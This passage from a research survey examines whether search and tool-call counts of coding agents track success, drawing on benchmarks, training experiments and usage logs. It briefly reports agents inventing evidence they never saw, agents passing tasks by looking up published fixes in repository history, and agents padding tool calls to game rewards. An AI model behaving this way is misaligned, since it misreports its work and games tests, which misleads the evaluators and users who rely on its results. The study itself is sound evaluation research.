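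Visiting more of the required pages did not always lead to better decisions. On tasks about moderating Reddit posts, Mistral Large and Mistral Small 4 both visited 44.5% of the required pages, but their decision scores were 73.3% and 44.0%, respectively. The models also sometimes cited evidence they had never seen. Sakib and colleagues found invented facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs, so the log is a more reliable record of what an agent checked than the agent's own account.

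The researchers also gave the agents hints about where to look. On tasks about online shopping disputes, the share of required pages visited rose by an average of 16.0 percentage points, and decision scores rose by 11.4. On the Wikipedia tasks, the hints raised the share of pages visited by only 3.2 points and did not consistently improve decisions. The reported gains in pages visited are based on the better of two kinds of hint for each model and type of task, so they probably overstate the gains from using one kind of hint throughout.

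## Experiments that change how much an agent searches

Researchers can make the same model search much more or much less by changing its tools, harness, files, reasoning effort or training, but its success doesn't consistently rise or fall with the number of searches. These experiments start from the same model, so they avoid a problem with most earlier comparisons, where agents that searched more also differed in other ways.

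### Different tools for the same work

*The Devil Is in the Interface* tested three models with six sets of tools. Each model attempted 65 bug reports ten times with each set, for 11,700 runs in total. The sets allowed roughly the same operations, so differences in behavior between sets should come from how the tools present those operations. The baseline was a plain shell, and one alternative added the plain-English search tool described earlier.

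Each model's pass rate was broadly similar with all six sets of tools, but the search tool changed what the agents read. To measure this, the researchers counted a file as highly relevant if agents had read it in at least three successful runs with each set of tools.

| Model | Recall, shell only | Recall, with search tool | Precision, shell only | Precision, with search tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
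| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40.6% | 45.2% | 93.8% | 89.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.8% | 60.1% | 93.9% | 84.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 64.3% | 91.9% | 81.6% |

The agents found more of the relevant files but also read more irrelevant ones. They varied more in which files they read across repeated runs on the same task, yet most runs ended in similar fixes. The increase in recall may have been too small to matter, or the agents may not have needed the extra relevant files. With only 65 tasks, a gain of a few points in the pass rate could also have gone unnoticed.

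Another set replaced the shell with Python, so the agent wrote short programs that could search, read and edit in one step.

| Model | Steps, shell | Steps, Python | Tokens of tool output, shell | Tokens of tool output, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 77 | 46 | 15,228 | 15,992 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 47 | 23,670 | 26,298 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 55 | 32,707 | 28,915 |

Runs took 28% to 40% fewer steps, while the amount of text the tools returned changed by 12% at most. The ytmusicapi example showed the same contrast between two models, but here it appears within each model. An evaluator who counted steps would conclude that the Python agents investigated much less, even though they saw about as much text.

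A third set added small, separate tools for searching, viewing and editing. With them, Sonnet 4.5 took 8% more steps and Kimi K2.5 took 5% more, but Qwen3-Coder-30B took 33% fewer. The two stronger models had been combining more operations in each shell command, and the small tools split those operations up. Qwen3-Coder-30B combined fewer operations and made many more mistakes in the shell, which the small tools largely prevented. As a result, it took more steps than Kimi K2.5 with the shell alone and fewer with the small tools. A measure of capability should not reverse the order of the models when only the tools change.

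### The same model in another harness

Raghavendra and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made about 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in their makers' harnesses as in mini-SWE-agent at the same reasoning effort. This held across all three parts of SWE Atlas, and both models also scored higher with those harnesses.

| Model | Pass rate, mini-SWE-agent | Pass rate, maker's harness | Gain in points (approximate 95% interval) |
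|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 43.5% | 5.5 (0.8 to 10.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.8% | 34.9% | 3.1 (−1.4 to 7.6) |

The intervals use the same rough calculation as the earlier comparison of these two models. Both models improved on all three kinds of task, but only GPT-5.4's gain is clearly above zero.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that more investigation helps, but the makers' harnesses also changed the instructions and added tools for planning and delegating work. Some of the additional calls went to those tools, not to searching. A maker's harness also doesn't always help. Opus 4.7 scored lower on test writing in Claude Code (38.5%) than in mini-SWE-agent (43.3%).

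The harness may matter less for newer models. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 100 coding tasks in several harnesses. A harness with no general instructions and only a shell gave about the same accuracy as Claude Code and Codex, which often cost twice as much. The extra cost is not evidence of more searching, because Claude Code sends the model about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before any work begins, compared with 240 for the bare harness.

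A short addition to the prompt can also move two counts of an agent's activity in opposite directions. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna to group its tool calls, the average number of steps per run fell 19%, from 32.0 to 26.0, but the number of tool calls rose 11%, from 37.6 to 41.6. Luna sometimes added unnecessary calls to have something to group.

### Moving the files

Park and colleagues also tested how the layout of files affects searching. They used OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about a large collection of documents, because they could rearrange the documents without changing the questions or answers. One layout put every file in a single folder with a descriptive name. Another spread the files over a tree of folders ten levels deep and gave them random names.

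Agents made 3 to 6 search turns per run in the single folder and 7 to 16 in the tree, depending on the model and harness. An evaluator who compared runs from the two layouts could easily mistake the extra searches for thoroughness or inefficiency. The researchers compared the layouts by search turns and cost, not accuracy, so the result can't show whether the extra searches made up for the harder layout.

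The number of directories visited already depends on how a project arranges its files, and it would differ even more between these layouts. An agent can visit at most one directory in the first layout, but may pass through ten levels of folders to read a single document in the second.

The researchers then gave agents an index of the documents that they could query like a database. The index cut search calls by up to 80%, and agents reached the right files in 5.6 turns instead of 8.1. But on coding tasks, agents hardly used a similar index, making 0.2 lookups per run compared with 4.8 on the documents. According to Park and colleagues, the models already knew how the repositories were organized and could often name the right file from memory. A low search count on a famous open-source project may therefore reflect what a model remembers, and the same model might search far more in a company's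 private code.

### Raising the reasoning effort

Higher reasoning effort makes the same model take many more actions. Badertdinov and Golubev also analyzed how these extra actions were distributed for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, using two runs on each of 110 tasks.

| Average per run | Low effort | Extra-high effort | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 54.4 | +23.0 (16.5 to 27.8) |
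| Exploration and reading | 14.4 | 27.1 | +12.7 (11.0 to 14.5) |
| Edits | 5.4 | 8.3 | +3.0 (2.3 to 3.6) |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 5.4 | +0.7 (−1.8 to 2.3) |
| Actions after the last productive step | 6.1 | 5.6 | −0.5 (−5.6 to 2.5) |

Exploration and reading account for 55% of the increase in actions. Their share of all actions rose only from 46% at low effort to 50% at extra-high effort, so the agent did more of almost everything. It also reviewed its changes after the final edit in 67% of runs, up from 13%.

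Badertdinov and Golubev take the last row of the table as a sign that the extra actions were not unproductive repetition. This support is limited because a productive step is defined as either an edit to ordinary code or a passing test. An agent that ran 20 pointless searches and then made one edit would have no unproductive actions by this measure.

They do not report pass rates by effort level, so the comparison shows a large change in the count but not how that change affected success. Even a higher pass rate would not show whether the searches helped, because the agent also had more time to think, made more edits and checked its work more often.

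### Giving every agent the same budget

If the amount of exploration determined how well an agent understood a codebase, agents with equal budgets should understand it about equally well. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tested six models on three generated Python projects of 27 to 30 files each. Each agent had 20 actions for opening files, searching and inspecting code, and after every three it wrote a map of which files depended on which others and how. The score is the F1 of the links in the final map.

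| Model | Files opened | Map score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15 | 0.676 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0.664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 0.470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 0.147 |

Sonnet 4.6 opened one more file than Gemini 3 Flash and scored more than four times as high. Some of the weaker agents read the relevant code but left it out of their maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, built a reasonable map by its ninth action and then lost 12 correct links in a single update.

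The score also depends on how well a model follows the format. Clearer instructions for writing the map raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.328 to 0.469. Sapunov ran each model only once per project and calls the results preliminary, so the exact ranking may not hold. But the number of files opened can't explain such a large gap between the top two models and the bottom two.

Two of the models also did the task with files chosen for them, which separates the choice of files from the number opened. With the most connected files, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.676 to 0.737 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.469 to 0.641. Gemini also scored 0.561 when it read what GPT-5.3-Codex had found instead of exploring. Showing the whole project at once raised Gemini's score to 0.696 but lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's to 0.457, possibly because GPT-5.3-Codex had trouble with so many files at once.

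Sapunov varied the action budget only for simple programs that follow fixed rules. A program that opened files at random scored 0.056 with 10 actions, 0.538 with 20 and 0.632 with 25. One that looked at configuration files first scored 0.175, 0.577 and 0.626. More exploration helped both programs, and choosing files well mattered most when the budget was small. With 25 actions, either program could open most of the project, so the choice of files made little difference. Language models may not gain as steadily, since these programs retain everything they read.

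### Training for success and for efficiency

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks with a reward and makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. Researchers can therefore change how much a model searches by changing the reward.

*Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training three sizes of Qwen3.5. The standard method, GRPO, rewarded only success, while the paper's own method, HERO, also rewarded low token use. The results below are for SWE-bench Verified.

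| Model | Before training | Trained for success | Trained for success and efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32.8%, 4.5M tokens | 37.4%, 6.8M tokens | 40.0%, 4.5M tokens |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0%, 4.5M tokens | 47.0%, 5.9M tokens | 49.2%, 3.5M tokens |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 57.2%, 2.9M tokens | 59.2%, 5.2M tokens | 60.6%, 2.7M tokens |

Pass rates and token use both rise from the first column of results to the second. In the last column, pass rates are higher still, but token use is about the same as before training or lower. The same pattern appeared on a second benchmark covering nine programming languages. Tokens are only a rough guide to searching, and the gains in pass rate between the two methods are small (1.4 to 2.6 points here). Still, a model can clearly improve whether its token use rises or falls.

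The efficiency reward avoids teaching agents to give up early. It has no weight on a task until more than 60% of the model's attempts succeed. Above that, the weight is 0.3 × (*p* − 0.6) / 0.4, where *p* is the share that succeed, so it is 0.15 at 80% and 0.3 at 100%. The reward compares each attempt's token use only with that of other attempts that had the same outcome, and it never credits a failed attempt for using few tokens.

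### Rewards and penalties for searching

In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained models with fewer than two billion parameters to find the files a fix would change. In one version, each turn after the second cut the reward by 1%, up to a total of 8%. An agent whose answer scored 0.80 would receive 0.80 × 0.96 = 0.768 if it took six turns. Another search therefore raised the reward only if it improved the answer by more than about 1%. Agents that never searched or never submitted an answer received a separate penalty of 0.5.

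The penalty's effect depended on the search tool. Agents that could search by meaning with colgrep settled on only a few searches. Under the same penalty, those that had to match exact text with `grep` kept using more turns, probably because they had to guess the names used in the code and try again when they were wrong.

Searching less did not make the colgrep agents worse at finding files. A trained Qwen3-1.7B using colgrep averaged about two retrieval calls and reached a file F1 of 67.3% on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 63.8% for the trained `grep` version. But the `grep` version was much better at naming functions, with an F1 of 25.1% against 9.5%, so which agent looks better depends on whether the next step needs a file or a function.

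Rewards that favor more calls can keep an agent from answering. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained an agent to answer chemistry questions that required an average of 3.15 tool calls. One reward counted only recall of the required calls, with no penalty for extra ones. With that reward, the agent learned to make 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats. Its recall reached 98%, but its precision fell to 20%, and in 97% of runs it used up its budget without answering. With rewards that also counted precision, it made 3.1 to 3.2 calls per question and always finished.

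*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports a milder version with agents that answer questions about images. A bonus for using tools sharply increased their use but raised accuracy only modestly. Under ordinary training, tool use fell almost to zero while accuracy improved. Models that never had the tools finished with lower accuracy, however, so the tools seem to have helped the other models learn even though those models later mostly stopped using them. By contrast, in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training on number puzzles raised both accuracy and tool use, which went from less than one call per run to about one.

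Models can also keep a tool-use habit after training stops rewarding it. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models first practised using tools and then trained without any bonus for doing so. They kept making three to five calls per question, while models that had skipped the first stage made about one. *CodeScout* (2026) rewarded turn count directly in code search. Its largest agent kept running out of steps without answering, so the researchers added a reward for finishing in exactly the maximum number of turns. A high turn count from an agent trained this way may reflect that reward more than how hard the agent found the task.

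*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty for tool calls early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) therefore bases the number of penalty-free calls on the task, so a task that requires four calls allows six before any penalty applies. *A^2Agent* (2026) rewards a code-searching agent each time it finds a new required location, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a successful search.

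An agent's success rate can fall along with its step count even when it isn't penalized for taking more steps. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) used a second model to score gpt-5-mini's possible next actions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The average run fell from 15.2 steps to 12.2, and the pass rate fell from 57% to 51%. With so few tasks, the drop in pass rate could be due to chance.

### Whether the searches themselves cause success

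Each of these experiments on language models changes something besides the number of searches. A new harness brings new instructions, higher effort brings more edits and checks, and training can alter everything the model does. When the pass rate rises along with the search count, these experiments therefore can't show how much of the increase, if any, came from the extra searches.

A more direct test would limit only searches, leaving edits and test runs unrestricted. An evaluator could run one agent on the same 200 tasks with limits of 5, 10 and 20 searches, and again with no limit. If the pass rate rose between 5 and 10 searches and then levelled off, searches beyond the tenth would rarely help on those tasks. The limit would have to apply to individual commands and the amount of text they return. Otherwise the agent could fit more work into each step, as the Python agents did.

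The closest existing experiments changed what an agent finds rather than how often it searches. Zhang and colleagues raised the repair rate on easier issues by showing an agent more of the required code, and GPT-5 solved more tasks when a message confirmed that it had opened a relevant file. Both results suggest finding and recognizing the right code helps an agent succeed. Extra searches should help when they lead to that code, but an agent that already has it may gain nothing from searching again.

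## Records of everyday use and cases where counts misled

Logs of everyday use cover a wider range of requests than benchmarks do, and they record how much of an agent's searching repeats earlier searches. But they seldom record whether the work was correct, so they can't show whether agents that search more do better.

### New searches and repeated ones

The largest of these logs, from DeepResearchGym, covers web documents, not code. DeepResearchGym is a search service that developers can connect to their own agents. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests sent to it between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, using the time between queries and how closely their topics matched. For a sample of sessions with two to ten queries, they used a language model to sort each change from one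 query to the next into one of four classes.

| Class | Example | Share of changes | Overlap in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (a different aspect of the topic) | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" → "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37.1% | 7% |
| Repetition (the same question again) | "Handi-Snacks parent company" → "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32.2% | 78% |
| Specialization (a narrower question) | "Recent climate data Durban" → "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 21.8% | 23% |
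| Generalization (a broader question) | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" → "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9.0% | 23% |

The overlap is the number of documents that both queries returned, divided by the number that either returned. Specialization and generalization both refine the previous query. Together they make up 31% of the changes, so exploration, repetition and refinement each account for roughly a third.

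A total count gives all of these searches equal weight. Suppose two agents have the same count of ten searches, and each search returns ten documents. If the first agent only repeats itself, with the average overlap for repetition, each search after the first adds about 1.2 new documents, and the agent sees about 21 in all. If the second agent only explores, each later search adds up to 8.6 new documents, for a total of up to 88.

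A milder version of this occurs in real sessions. Sessions for finding simple facts and sessions that required reasoning both averaged 4.03 queries. But repetition made up 33.7% of the changes in fact-finding sessions, compared with 18.2% in reasoning sessions, while exploration made up 36.1% in fact-finding sessions and 47.6% in reasoning sessions. The share of repetition also grew during fact-finding sessions, reaching 42.7% by the ninth step.

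An agent may repeat a search to check an answer, so repeated searches aren't necessarily wasted. Ning and colleagues point out that they can't tell checking from being stuck, because the logs don't record whether the final answer was right. The logs also don't identify the model behind each request, so they can't be used to compare strong and weak models.

The classes may not carry over neatly to code. An agent that searches for `discountCode` after `discount_code` is looking for the same thing, but `grep` matches exact text and could return completely different lines. Repeated searches in a codebase may therefore find more new material than repeated searches on the web.

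### Tool use in ordinary coding sessions

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues published records of their own daily work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, mostly at the University of Washington. The data cover 43 developers, 4,265 sessions and 432,510 tool calls between September 2025 and June 2026. A session is a whole conversation, and a request is one thing the developer asked for within it.

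| Tool calls | Average | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per request | 10.8 | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Per session | 101.4 | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |

Half of all requests needed two tool calls or fewer, but a small number of very long ones raised the average to almost 11. An agent's average count in everyday use therefore depends heavily on how many long jobs its users give it.

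Counting searches by tool name makes them seem rare in these sessions. In Claude Code, the shell accounted for 47.0% of calls, file reading for 22.8% and editing for 13.0%. The two dedicated search tools, Grep for text and Glob for file names, accounted for 2.3% and 0.7%. By the same method, Codex would have almost no searches, because it has no commonly used search tool and runs its searches through the shell.

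Nobody can recover those shell searches from the published data, because Zhu and colleagues removed the command text to protect privacy. Total tool calls are a poor substitute, because 21.7% of Codex's calls were to a tool that mainly waits for a running command or interrupts it.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) kept the shell commands in *SWE-chat*, a dataset of about 2.0 million tool calls by several coding agents, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions. Text searches made up 7.7% of the calls, counting both the dedicated search tool and the shell commands `grep` and `rg` (a faster alternative to `grep`). This is more than three times the share in the Washington data, though the developers and agents also differed. The share would be higher under the definition used by Raghavendra and colleagues, who also count commands such as `ls`, `cd` and `find` as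 searches. *SWE-chat* groups those commands with ones that create, copy and delete files, in a category that makes up 12.3% of the calls.

Datasets define "session" differently, so comparing averages per session can mislead. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions from public projects on GitHub, nearly all by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and found an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. Each of these sessions is one run in response to one request, so the closer comparison is with the Washington average of 10.8 calls per request, and Copilot made about four times as many. Compared with the Washington average of 101.4 calls per session, Copilot would appear to have made less than half as many.

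Everyday requests also differ from benchmark tasks in what they ask for. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the most common specific purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code (18.2%), ahead of writing new code (12.1%). In a quarter of sessions, the developer wrote all the code that went into the project. A run with 30 searches and no edits would probably fail a bug-fixing benchmark, but it may be what a developer wanted.

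### Whether the work was correct

Everyday work doesn't come with a benchmark's tests, so researchers have to judge it by what people did with it. The Washington data contain no measure of success. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the agents' code survived into the developers' commits (saved changes to the project). This figure doesn't show how much of the code was correct, because developers may keep incorrect code or delete correct code after a change of plan.

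Baumann and colleagues' data also leave out many failures, because a session is included only if the developer commits something afterwards. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. They calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. Sessions in which the developer gives up after a long, fruitless search are the most likely to be missing.

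Richards and colleagues include failed sessions and link each session to its pull request, a proposed change that the project's developers can accept (merge) or reject. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of outcome in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, which covers 7,581 pull requests by Copilot. Developers merged 69% of them. Copilot's first run tended to have fewer iterations when developers later merged the pull request.

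This matches the benchmark finding that failed runs are longer, and task difficulty may again explain it. Merging is also only a rough measure of correctness. Some developers gave Copilot the same issue several times, so a correct pull request could go unmerged because they had chosen another.

Human help further complicates the comparison. Developers merged 78% of the pull requests on which they had commented to ask Copilot for more work, compared with 62% of the others. Copilot's run after the first such comment was on average 20.8 iterations shorter than the run before it. Sohail and colleagues examined 20 pull requests in detail and found that many of these follow-up requests were small and specific, so the shorter runs don't show that Copilot had become more efficient.

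### Successful searches that found nothing

Individual cases can show why a count misled in more detail than these large datasets can. They can prove that counts sometimes mislead, but not how often, especially as people tend to publish the most striking examples. Of the four cases below, only the first comes with a rate, and it applies to a single product.

The first case concerns Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon. Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes searches that found nothing but were logged as successful. The agent would limit a search to Python files with `*.py`, which in many tools covers every folder. In Kiro's search tool, that pattern excluded subfolders, and the agent needed `**/*.py` to include them. The tool reported no error, so the agent concluded that the files did not exist.

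The mistake affected 26.1% of these searches and about 23% of sessions. After each failed search, the agent spent about five extra turns trying other queries, opening files one by one and looking through folders. The average across all searches was about 1.3 extra turns. The agent ran the additional searches and visited the additional directories to work around a poorly described tool, but an evaluator could easily have taken them for thoroughness.

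Kiro added one line to the tool's description, and the share of searches with the wrong pattern fell to 0.3%. Any resulting drop in the agent's search count would not reflect a change in the model's capability. Kiro does not report how the change affected total searches or the share of tasks completed, so it is unclear how much the mistake had inflated the count or whether it had caused tasks to fail.

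### Passing or exploring without understanding

In the second case, some agents passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by looking up the published fix in the repository's history, according to a Datacurve audit reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Such a run can look like a successful investigation, as with the test-writing tasks in SWE Atlas.

Pass results on this benchmark can be wrong even when an agent works honestly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, for example because the tests reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. The broken tasks weaken nilenso's comparison of four models, which used almost the same tasks, but they would change the models' ranking only if they affected some models more than others.

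In the third case, an ordinary program, with no model, wrote all 12.2 million logs in a public dataset for about $13. In each log, an agent seems to explore a repository and then edit it. The program starts with a project's files and the known fix for a real issue. It chooses where the "agent" looks first using a ranking method that begins from the files in the fix, and adds some random variation to keep the logs from being identical. It works out what `grep` or `cat` would have printed from the text of the files, without ever running a command, and fills in the agent's "thoughts" from templates.

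The program's logs look realistic enough that a panel of language models often preferred them to real logs from a small language model. In this test, run by the dataset's makers, the panel compared one log from each source for each of 210 issues and chose the program's log in 70.5% of cases, excluding ties. The small model has 1.7 billion parameters and is far weaker than the agents that evaluators usually test, so the result does not show that the program could pass for a leading agent.

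The dataset is an extreme example of why a measure of capability has to be hard to game. An evaluator could count the searches, file reads and directories in these logs as in any other logs, but the counts would not measure problem-solving ability, because the program had the answer before it started. Even search recall could be high, since the program uses the files in the fix to choose where to look.

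### An hour of searching in Kubernetes

The fourth case comes from Sourcegraph, which sells code search tools and so has an interest in showing that agents search badly without them. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* describes an agent that had to trace how Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, allocates a certain kind of resource. The code has 1.4 million lines in 22,000 files. The agent searched for the relevant term, got hundreds of results, and followed references from file to file. After 100 minutes, it had written nothing and scored zero.

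With Sourcegraph's tools, the same model finished in 89 seconds and scored 0.90 out of 1. It ran eight keyword searches and six searches by meaning, then used a single request to list every place that used a particular piece of code. In the long run, the agent never found a way to narrow down where to look, though the run's length could be mistaken for thoroughness. Sourcegraph does not say how many searches that run contained, so the two runs can be compared by time but not by number of searches.

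A second example from the same account does give counts, but they measure different things. On a refactoring task, an agent without the company's tools made 96 tool calls in 84 minutes and scored 0.32, while an agent with them made five searches in 4.4 minutes and scored 0.68. Sourcegraph presents this as a ratio of 96 to 5, but the 96 includes every kind of tool call and the 5 includes only searches. The second agent must also have made edits, so the true gap in tool calls is smaller than the ratio suggests.

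Both examples come from a set of 1,281 runs on more than 40 large open-source projects. The overall results are less dramatic, with runs using the company's tools 38% faster and 30% cheaper on average. The tools raised the average score by 0.259 on codebases of 400,000 to 2 million lines, but lowered it by 0.080 on smaller ones, where `grep` usually worked well enough. On some tasks, agents with the tools took longer than those without, because they found more code to read and still had to do the same work.

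## How to read search counts beside pass rates

Two research teams have published ways to report an agent's results together with how it reached them, and neither team uses a raw search count as a score.

### Comparing a run with successful ones

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scores a run by how closely it resembles other runs that passed the same task. Its main dataset has 1,815 runs by eight models in the OpenHands harness, on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) is an unrelated benchmark of interactive coding agents.

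The scoring program first labels each action as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. Labels can depend on earlier actions, so reading a file usually counts as exploration before the agent edits it and as verification afterwards. A `grep` always counts as exploration.

The program then merges five passing runs of the task into a map. Runs share a path where they take equivalent actions and branch where they differ. The map never includes the run being scored.

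Finally, the program gives the run a score out of 100. A quarter of the score is coverage, the share of the best-matching route that the run also took. Another quarter is coherence, which rewards moving forward from exploring to editing to testing:

- coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

A blind retry repeats a similar action without working out what went wrong. If a run has 12 transitions, of which six are forward moves, two are backward moves and four are blind retries, its coherence is 6/8 × 8/12 = 0.5. The other half of the score depends on which stages of work the run included (18%), the order of those stages (12%), how closely individual actions match the map (10%) and whether the run passed (10%).

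Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "Ideal" if it scores at least 70 and "Lucky" if it scores below 47. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 20.2% were Ideal and 10.7% were Lucky.

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passing runs | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
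| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o moved the furthest, from eighth to third, but it is still the weakest of these models at solving the tasks. The quality ranking includes only runs that passed, and GPT-4o failed almost two thirds of its runs. Easier tasks don't seem to explain its rise, because the quality ranking was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once.

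A search count would be a poor way to find the lucky passes, because they range from very short runs to very long ones.

| Type of lucky pass | Share of lucky passes | Average actions | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fix that the agent never tested | 16% | 3.2 | 34,000 |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 34% | 12.1 | 162,000 |
| Valid fix by an unusual route | 12% | 15.5 | 233,000 |
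| Repeated attempts until one worked | 34% | 35.6 | 857,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 4% | 50.4 | 1,377,000 |

Only five of the 122 lucky passes involved excessive exploration, and all five were by GPT-4.1. In one, the agent made a one-line fix to Django with its sixth action, confirmed at its 43rd that the tests passed, and then explored for another 57 actions.

Agents looked at files outside the map more often in failed runs (9.6%) than in passing ones (6.1%). But among passing runs, they did so more often in Ideal runs (6.6%) than in Lucky ones (0.8%). Ideal runs were longer and more thorough, which gave agents more chances to open an irrelevant file.

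### Comparing agents by the structure of their runs

Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, look for specific patterns in a run instead of giving it a single score. They ran five combinations of harness and model once on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their program sorts the actions in every log into the same nine kinds, such as searching, reading and writing, and labels the result of each action. For example, it labels a search or read "off-anchor" if it worked but looked outside the files that the reference solution changed.

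The program then checks each run for named patterns, such as a "search loop", which is at least ten searches or file reads in a row with no edit or test between them. It also lines up a failed run with a successful run on the same task, matching as many actions as it can in the same order. It then reports whether the two runs differ in the files they worked with, the stability of their edits or how they finished.

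The table below gives the median for each combination, apart from the share of tasks solved.

| Harness and model | Tasks solved | Steps | Tool calls | Off-anchor actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 24 | 41 | 14.3% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 77.4% | 27 | 25 | 17.6% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 71.6% | 33 | 33 | 18.1% |
| OpenCode, Opus 4.6 | 71.4% | 17 | 16.5 | 10.2% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 14 | 22 | 23.0% |

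In OpenCode, GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 solved almost the same share of tasks, but GLM-5 made twice as many tool calls. Codex and Claude Code were also close in tasks solved. Codex made 64% more tool calls but took fewer steps, so which agent looks busier depends on whether you count tool calls or steps.

Search loops occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. They also occurred in 34.2% of runs on the easiest tasks and 67.6% on the hardest, so task difficulty may account for much of the gap between failed and successful runs. The pattern held on 266 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which makes a search loop the most consistent warning sign that Shu and colleagues found. It is still a weak sign, since their figures imply that about 66% of runs with a search loop passed, compared with 78% of runs without one.

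Differences in the files two runs worked with can be even less informative. When GPT-5.4 solved a task in one harness and failed it in the other, the two runs worked with different files 95% of the time. But the figure was 93% in a comparison that was not limited to failures, so a difference in files is weak evidence of why a run failed. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 38.5% and 18.6%, so a difference in files is a more useful clue.

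### Unusual routes to a correct fix

A score based on earlier successes may penalise an agent for solving a task in a new way. Anthropic warns that agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not expect, and says it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), comparing runs with a single reference path penalises legitimate exploration.

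Sahoo and colleagues reduce this problem by putting several successful routes on each map and scoring the order of the work as well as the route. About 53% of passing runs overlapped little with the map but moved through the work in a sensible order, and the combined score generally rated them Solid, the tier between Lucky and Ideal. Leaving out the 15 lucky passes that took a valid but unusual route lowers the lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4% and does not change how the models rank on it.

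Those 15 runs show that the method still underrates some good work. In one of them, the agent reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and tested the fix in 14 actions. The run scored 37 because it covered only 11.3% of the route on the map. The coherence formula also counts searching again after a test as a backward move, even if the test gave the agent a good reason to do so.

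Penalising agents for not testing their work has a similar weakness. *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (Plantenberg and Damonte, 2026) examines 523 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in JetBrains' coding agent, Junie. In 123 runs, the agent never ran any code to check its change, and 68 of those (55%) passed. It did run a check in the other 400, and 50% of those passed. A missing test is not evidence that a fix is wrong, though the unchecked tasks may have been easier and skipping tests is still risky.

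Shu and colleagues' comparisons depend on which successful run they use as the reference. When they repeated the analysis with the shortest successful run for each task, the rating for file choice changed in only 0.7% of comparisons, but the rating for edit stability changed in 22.1%. Their method and Sahoo and colleagues' score are both better suited to choosing which logs a person should read than to overruling a pass.

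### Setting up a comparison

An evaluator who publishes search counts beside pass rates should give every agent the same harness, reasoning effort, step limit and prompt. If two products work only in their own harnesses, the evaluator should say that the results compare products, not models.

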